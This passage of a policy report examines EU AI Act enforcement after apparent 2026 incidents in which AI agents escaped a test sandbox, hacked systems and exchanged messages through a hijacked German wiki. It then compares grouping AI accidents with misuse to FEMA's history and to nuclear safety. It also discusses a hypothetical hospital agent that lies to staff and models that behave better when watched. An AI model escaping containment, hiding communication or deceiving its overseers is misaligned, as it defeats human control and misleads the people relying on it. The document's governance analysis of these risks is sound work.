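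The staff is small for this much work. The Next Web reported in July that the unit with the new powers had 36 people. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of the month that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Both figures may refer to the same team, or the new hires may roughly double it. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

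Some of the expertise will come from contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six lots of technical help with AI safety, worth about €9 million in total. One lot covers loss of control, and others cover the remaining specified risks. The category in the code therefore led directly to funding earmarked for loss of control, which is rare among the three governments' documents. But the whole tender, including the five other lots, is worth less than one year's funding for the American testing centre.

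### What the office did about the July intrusion

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, its officials told Reuters (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the office called each one a "simple request for information", but that answering them was complicated. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the recipients.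 Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports her explanation that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among these developers, so the August requests were not necessarily about the intrusion.

The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall models if necessary. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents. Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, reports that the office also demanded detailed information from both companies about the incidents in their cybersecurity tests. In mid-October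 Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating them.

A second case shows the limits of a duty to report. OpenAI filed an incident report about the abandoned German website that its agents had used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that Regnier confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived. The incident took place in the spring, and the public heard about it in September. If OpenAI filed only after the press reports, it was reporting something already known. Regnier also complained, in general terms, that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the remedies a company plans.

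None of these accounts mentions a fine or an order to change a model. That is a slow start given the danger, but normal for the EU. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of gaining the power to do so, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Models that never reach the market

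The investigation may fail because it is unclear whether the Act applies to a laboratory test. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope.

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Taken literally, these two provisions mean that the law does not cover the research model behind most of the July intrusion.

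The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing that a company does on purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data. The agents did reach the real world, but their escape from a sandbox fits that definition badly.

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. If European customers could already use the model when the test took place, the exclusion for testing before release would not protect OpenAI. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission would have a much harder case if the research model alone had carried out the same break-in.

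Supporters of a broader reading can cite recital 97. As quoted by Mishcon de Reya, it exempts models used for purely internal processes in some circumstances, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise states that a company that builds such a model into a system for its own use can't rely on the exemption for internal processes. Article 55 also refers to risks from a model's development, and the code covers a model's whole life, including the period before release.

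These arguments are good for a model that a company has finished and is using internally. They are weaker for one still in training or testing, because the same recital repeats the exclusion for research, and a recital can't override a binding article. Apollo Research similarly treats experiments and training before any deployment as outside the Act, and the status of internally deployed models as partly uncertain. Location is another difficulty, because the Act defines putting a system into service for a company's own use as use "in the Union", and OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in California.

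The European rules may not cover models used only inside the company that developed them, which is probably their largest gap. A company's most capable model is usually one it has not yet released, and the summer's incidents happened during tests. California's law expressly covers internal use, though its threshold for harm is higher than the EU's.

### Armies, power grids and national authorities

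The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not affect each country's responsibility for its own national security. The exclusion refers to systems, so a commercial model that an army also buys should remain subject to the rules on models, while the army's own targeting or intelligence system would be excluded. If soldiers lost control of such a system, the AI Office would have no role in supervising it, and each defence ministry would have to set its own rules.

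In July 2026, the EU changed who supervises civilian systems. The AI Office now supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. Critical infrastructure is an exception, so a national authority still supervises a system that helps to run a power grid even if its maker also developed the model. The AI Office, which knows the model, therefore does not supervise its use in one of the places where a failure would do most harm.

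The authorities can help each other, but the process is slow. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the office has 30 days to reply. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company that the office supervises, the office can take up to four months to say whether it will act.

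The Act may give authorities little to enforce against the hospital's purchasing agent, which lies about dropping a supplier. The AI Office would supervise the agent if one company made both the agent and its model, while a national authority would do so if a local software firm built the agent on somebody else's model. Neither would have many rules to apply to the agent itself, because buying supplies is probably not a high-risk use under the Act. The model's developer should have tested for misalignment before release, but one dishonest purchasing agent is not a risk to the EU as a whole.

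### Who would lead in an emergency?

Suppose AI agents escape from a company, spread through the computers of several European electricity firms and cause blackouts in three countries. The developer would have two days to tell the AI Office after learning that its model was involved. The electricity firms would send an early warning to their national cyber authorities within 24 hours under the NIS2 directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, and would most likely describe an attack by an unknown intruder.

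ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps those national authorities cooperate and supports a network for managing large cyber crises. It specialises in intruders and the AI Office in models. If each receives only the information in its own field, investigators in the three countries might spend days looking for a hostile state.

The AI Act does not specify who would take charge. Member states are responsible for their own emergencies, and the EU mainly coordinates their responses. The Commission runs a centre that sends help such as generators and rescue teams, and governments can coordinate political decisions through the Council, where their ministers meet. The centre and the Council could deal with the blackouts, but they have no powers over an AI developer.

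The Commission's strongest tool, withdrawing or recalling a model, is also a poor fit. It stops customers from using the model but does not shut down copies already running on other people's servers, and a research model that was never on the market can't be withdrawn from it. The Commission could demand that the developer take other measures and fine it for refusing, but those procedures suit cases where the company has time to exchange letters with the regulator. Britain's Cabinet Office at least has a rule for choosing a lead department once an unfamiliar emergency begins, whereas in the EU the body supervising the developer would still not be the one commanding the emergency response.

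### The five questions

| Question | AI Act | Code of practice and practice since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Systemic risk, regardless of intent; recital 110 names both misuse and unintended control problems | Separate: loss of control is one of four specified risks |
| Responsible body | The AI Office, with exclusive powers over general-purpose models; no lead for emergencies | The AI Office, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic |
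| Money | No sum for loss of control | One of six lots in a tender worth about €9 million |
| Measurement | Developers' evaluations; the AI Office may run its own | Capabilities, propensities and affordances, against criteria each company sets |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents, without undue delay | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU best fits the idea that giving a risk its own category makes someone responsible for it. The code named loss of control a year before the July intrusion, so the summer's escapes can't explain the category, though they may explain the American definition of October 2026. The tender's funding followed the code's list almost item by item.

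Lawmakers had already made the AI Office responsible for every systemic risk in 2024, when the binding text did not mention loss of control. The office would have been in charge even if the code had put runaway agents under cyber offence. Listing loss of control separately means developers have to test for it even if they think it unlikely, and it gives the office a reason to pay somebody who understands it.

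## Sorting risks by intent or by consequence: the arguments and the precedent of FEMA

The EU's code of practice gives loss of control its own category, while most American federal documents place it among security threats or leave it out. American emergency planners faced a similar choice after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which had dealt with disasters of every kind, became part of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress had created to counter terrorism. Two and a half years later Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and official inquiries examined how the move had affected FEMA.

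### All hazards, or terrorism and the rest

FEMA worked on the all-hazards principle, which means preparing for any large emergency, whether the cause is an attack, an accident or a natural disaster. The principle sorts emergencies by their consequences. A collapsed building needs the same search teams whether a bomb or an earthquake brought it down. FEMA's plans had covered terrorism long before 2001.

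President George W. Bush proposed giving FEMA all the work of preparing for terrorism. Congress instead gave that work to a former Justice Department office with a background in law enforcement. The 2002 Act, as quoted by the Heritage Foundation, left FEMA responsible for "nonterrorist-related disasters". The law put hurricanes and terrorism in the same department but divided the preparation for them by intent, so both sides in the argument about AI can cite it.

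In January 2004 Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, moved many of FEMA's preparedness grants to another office. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had warned Ridge that separating preparation from response could make the response "ineffective and uncoordinated". The next secretary, Michael Chertoff, decided in July 2005 to take away FEMA's remaining preparedness work, but the change took effect only in October, after Hurricane Katrina.

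### Twelve scenarios out of fifteen

GAO's *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve* (2005) appeared seven weeks before Hurricane Katrina. It describes 15 scenarios that a White House council had written as a basis for national planning. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

None was an accident. The council left out industrial and transport accidents and floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. It reasoned that responders already had well-tested plans for such events, or that a larger scenario required the same skills. DHS officials added that they worried less about natural disasters because they had so much data on them.

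Planners broke the scenarios down into more than 1,600 tasks and derived 36 capabilities that police, firefighters, medical staff and other responders would need. Although most of the scenarios were attacks, GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to any emergency:

| Type of capability | For terrorism only | For any emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and communications | 0 | 2 |
| Prevention | 5 | 0 |
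| Protection | 1 | 4 |
| Response | 0 | 21 |
| Recovery | 0 | 3 |

One expert told the auditors that managing the Pentagon site on 11 September combined five familiar routines: those for a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. Of these, only the crime scene routine depended on anyone's intent.

Funding was much less balanced. In the 2005 fiscal year, almost three of every four dollars in the department's grants for responders went to programmes that Congress had created to deal with terrorism. Those programmes had grown from about $130 million a year in 2001 to $2.4 billion. All-hazards programmes had also grown, from about $103 million to $960 million, but their share of the funding had fallen from 44% to 29%.

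DHS officials replied that towns could use terrorism grants to buy equipment that was useful in any disaster. In 2004 the grants paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment, mostly radios, according to *A Failure of Initiative*, the House select committee's report on Katrina. But each purchase still had to have a use related to terrorism. Terry Ebbert, the head of homeland security for New Orleans, asked to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues and was refused. The funding rules also required almost all of Alabama's roughly 50 exercises a year to involve terrorism, although state officials thought a natural disaster was far more likely.

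### What the Katrina inquiries blamed

When Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, about 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant, and eight of its ten regions had only acting directors. Its national response teams had shrunk from at least 125 members each to about 25, and had no money for training. *A Failure of Initiative* concluded that these weaknesses in staffing, training and organisation had made FEMA's poor performance "all but inevitable".

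The inquiries disagreed over whether the new department was to blame. In its chapter *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, the Senate committee found no evidence that FEMA's place in DHS was itself a problem, and blamed the separation of preparation from response. The committee also argued against making FEMA independent again, because state officials would have to deal with one system for natural disasters and another for terrorism. Government Executive's *White House* (2006) reported that the White House's review supported Chertoff's decision to take preparedness away from FEMA.

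Representative Bill Shuster, who chaired the House subcommittee on emergency management, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued in *Shuster Looks At Why FEMA Failed, Finds Competing Missions Caused FEMA'S Neglect* that the agency had deteriorated because its disaster mission "cannot compete with DHS's terrorism prevention mission". Senators Akaka, Lautenberg and Pryor also dissented from their committee's recommendation, writing in *Additional Views* that FEMA had been more effective as an independent agency.

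FEMA's history gives some support to the committee's majority. The agency was independent when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, and it failed badly then too. It recovered under James Lee Witt, a director with emergency experience, without moving into a department. In 2005, Brown and most of his front office had joined the agency with little or no such experience.

The effect on FEMA's budget is harder to judge. Brown claimed that the agency's basic operating budget had fallen by 14.8% since it joined DHS, but DHS officials replied that most of the transfers followed work that had moved elsewhere. The Senate committee also blamed the levees around New Orleans and officials at every level of government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA*.

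The official scenarios did include a major hurricane, but listing the danger had not made the country ready for it. In fiscal year 2004, FEMA had asked for $100 million to plan for catastrophes, and DHS had turned down the request.

### A legal fence around the weaker mission

The Congressional Research Service (2006) counted nine bills to reorganise emergency management that members of Congress had introduced by April 2006, seven of which would have made FEMA independent again. Congress's reform that year kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) but protected it. Under the U.S. Code, FEMA remains a "distinct entity". The secretary may not substantially reduce its missions, and other parts of DHS may not take over its assets or functions for their own continuing use. According to FEMA's *Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act*, the law also gave the agency a stronger role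 in preparedness.

The reform didn't end the preference for counter-terrorism. Fortune (2020) quoted Chris Currie, a GAO director, as saying that most preparedness grants since 2001 had gone to counter-terrorism. Meanwhile, FEMA spent at least $460 billion between 2005 and 2019 cleaning up and rebuilding after natural disasters.

The legal protection also works only if someone enforces it. Democrats on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee have investigated how DHS diverted FEMA's resources to large immigration operations despite the 2006 law.

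### How far the comparison holds for AI

The main difference is in prevention. Nobody can prevent a hurricane, so every prevention capability on the 2005 list concerned terrorism. But developers can prevent many AI accidents by changing how they train and test models, so a similar list for AI would need a second set of prevention skills, such as detecting deception or avoiding rewards for cheating. Counter-terrorism and cybersecurity offices have had little reason to develop these skills. The overlap would probably be well below 30 capabilities out of 36.

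Planners left out floods and concentrated on attacks because they thought responders already understood ordinary disasters. By the same logic, cybersecurity agencies should write more scenarios about AI accidents, because they have decades of experience with human intruders but very little with AI agents that nobody instructed.

Loss of control is also in a weaker political position than disaster relief was. FEMA had an established staff, and state emergency managers complained loudly as it declined. If a mission with that much support lost money and staff when it was grouped with counter-terrorism, a new mission could easily lose them when grouped with cyber defence. But FEMA's leaders, budget and place in government all changed within a few years, so the case can't show how much damage the grouping did by itself.

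### The case for a single category

Supporters of grouping can argue that an agent needs the same skill to break into a power company on a criminal's orders as on its own initiative. An agency that knows which models have that skill therefore knows which ones to check for both dangers.

This works for hacking, but much AI harm requires no dangerous skill. The hospital's purchasing agent, for example, could do harm with only an account and a tendency to lie to the staff. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities.

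Many safeguards also work regardless of motive. Securing a model's weights makes it harder for a thief to steal them and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. AI control researchers plan for a misaligned model much as a bank plans for a dishonest employee.

Engineers have a method that analyzes safety and security in the same way, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The analyst begins with the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then maps who or what controls each part of the system, what commands they give and what information they get back. An accident happens when these controls no longer keep the system within its limits, which is possible even if every component works as intended.

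In the hospital, staff control the purchasing agent by giving it orders and reading its reports. If the reports are false, staff can't correct the agent, whether it wrote the falsehoods itself or a hacker inserted them. The analysis exposes this weak point in both cases, and an independent check of payments would help in either. But the method doesn't try to solve misalignment, so the hospital would still have an agent that lies even after catching the improper payments.

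The strongest argument for the all-hazards principle is that emergency services have to act before they know the cause. The principle also influences planning outside the United States. China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters in its emergency planning, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services.

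With AI agents, however, the cause may determine the fastest way to stop them. A developer whose agents have escaped can switch off those still running on its own computers, and usually wants to, but a hostile state will not switch off its agents to help its victims. A shared emergency plan would therefore need to include calling AI companies from the start.

Finally, security agencies already have money, staff and legal powers that a new office for misaligned AI would take years to acquire. FEMA's experience suggests that the money comes with conditions. Local officials could often get what they needed by describing it as protection against terrorism, but the boats for New Orleans did not qualify. A research team might similarly win a cyber defence grant to study whether an agent can break into a network, but struggle to get one to study why it lies about a supplier.

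### The case for separate categories

Opponents of grouping point out that misuse and misalignment need different remedies. Most measures against misuse restrict people. Governments prosecute criminals, and companies check their customers and close accounts. These measures don't help when an agent misbehaves without a criminal behind it, and the developer has to change the model instead. Hoffmann makes the related point that knowing who intended a harm shows policymakers whom to target.

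In practice, the remedies for misuse and misalignment overlap. Developers also train models to refuse criminals' requests, which changes the model, and limit what a misaligned agent can reach, which restricts its surroundings. This weakens the case for two separate agencies, but a single agency would still need people who understand training, because a model's refusal to help with a bomb is no evidence that it will report its own work honestly.

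A test of intent can also exclude an event altogether. NIST's draft guidelines on misuse excluded cases where an AI agent breaks into a computer system without being asked to, and the federal hacking law probably does too.

A category reserved for accidents also needs a test of intent, which is why the federal guidance of October 2026 has to exclude hijacked agents. A rule that describes only what happened, like the EU's definition of systemic risk, avoids this problem, so it is better than a separate category for accidents. But it can also miss serious events if it requires too much harm.

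The best argument for separation concerns testing. An agency can measure a model's skills thoroughly without learning whether the model would use them unasked.

Supporters of capability tests can fairly reply that a model's lack of a dangerous capability is reassuring whatever its tendencies. A model that can't copy itself to another server won't do so, however badly its developers trained it. Tests of tendencies are also less reliable, since models can often recognise them. But the reassurance lasts only as long as models fail the capability tests. As more of them pass, an agency that has never learned to study tendencies will have less and less evidence that models are safe.

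### Nuclear safety and nuclear security

The nuclear industry distinguishes safety, which covers accidents such as a failed cooling system, from security, which covers theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts. The same regulator can oversee both, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at civilian power plants in the United States.

Safety and security need different methods. A safety engineer can use records of past failures to estimate how often a pump will break, but a security planner can't predict sabotage this way, because a saboteur may choose to strike when the pump is already under repair. Safety and security advice can also conflict. Guards prefer locked doors, which can delay workers who need to reach a valve or escape. Safety engineers want other plants to learn from every failure, while security staff want to keep weaknesses secret. If one regulator is responsible for both,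 someone has to settle these conflicts.

After a release of radiation, the responses to accidents and attacks overlap again. GAO listed nuclear accidents and nuclear terrorism together among disasters with similar effects. Experts told its auditors that preparing for a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, requires skills that responders near nuclear plants regularly practise. Under the U.S. Code, FEMA runs the national programme for radiological emergencies.

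This arrangement, with one regulator, specialists in both accidents and attacks, and a shared emergency plan, would suit AI fairly well. But a misaligned model, unlike a reactor, may behave better when an inspector is watching. AI safety specialists therefore need some of the suspicion that nuclear plants leave to their security staff, so they would have to work with security specialists before an accident as well as after it.

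### Planning for a loss of control

A year before the Hugging Face intrusion, the research organisation RAND studied how governments could prepare for emergencies of this kind. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, consider cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. They found weaknesses at three stages:

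- **Detection.** Governments and developers had no agreed list of warning signs, and relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring.
- **Escalation.** No clear threshold determined when an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment.** Firewalls and other ordinary security tools were essential but might not be enough, especially if an AI system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

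The missing threshold became a practical problem in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff received an alert about the hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. Even if accidents had been in a different category, the staff would still have had no threshold for when to escalate.

Somani and colleagues recommend work that would fit different agencies. A cybersecurity agency could help developers protect their model weights and rehearse their emergency procedures. Research on alignment and on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, needs people who understand how models behave. Somani and colleagues also urge governments to consider compulsory incident reporting and to track computing resources.

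Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have worked extensively on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do once it has happened. The paper's proposed framework covers containing and neutralising the AI system, and making infrastructure and institutions resilient enough to limit the damage. These tasks correspond roughly to response and protection, the areas of the 2005 list where attacks and other disasters had the most in common. An all-hazards agency could therefore contribute most to this neglected work.

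A security plan can also list accidents separately. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) groups threats into three national security scenarios, one of which is loss of control. Industrial accidents did not have their own scenario in 2005. The paper borrows from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning because experts in those fields prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when. RAND also runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants act as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis over frontier AI.

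### Other explanations for a missing owner

Where a government groups accidents with misuse and nobody is responsible for loss of control, that gap may have a cause other than the grouping, such as politics. An administration that distrusts AI safety would probably neglect it under any heading. Leaders at the top of government knew that FEMA was weak in 2005. According to additional views in the Senate committee's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, Brown told President Bush after the Asian tsunami of 2004 that the agency could not respond to a catastrophe on that scale. If politics is the cause, the gap should open or close when the leadership changes, even if the list stays the same.

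Weak measurement could produce the same gap. Officials find it hard to justify spending on a danger they can't define or score. Apollo Research complained in November 2025 that policymakers had to act without a usable, shared understanding of loss of control. A new category doesn't supply better tests, though it can give researchers a reason to develop them, as the EU's tender may do. Measurement is also weak for deliberate threats, as the federal assessments of AI risks to infrastructure showed in 2024.

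Some officials may have doubted the risk. Before the escapes of summer 2026, a careful official with a limited budget could reasonably have put cyberattacks first. If that is the explanation, incidents should change policy quickly however risks are categorised, and the American guidance of October 2026 fits this. The way risks were grouped could still have delayed the response by sending earlier warnings to people who didn't recognise them.

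Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge, because an office can be responsible for a risk without the public knowing. For example, the unpublished American framework for testing frontier models may assign duties that do not appear in Trump's order, but a company can't report an accident to an office it doesn't know about.
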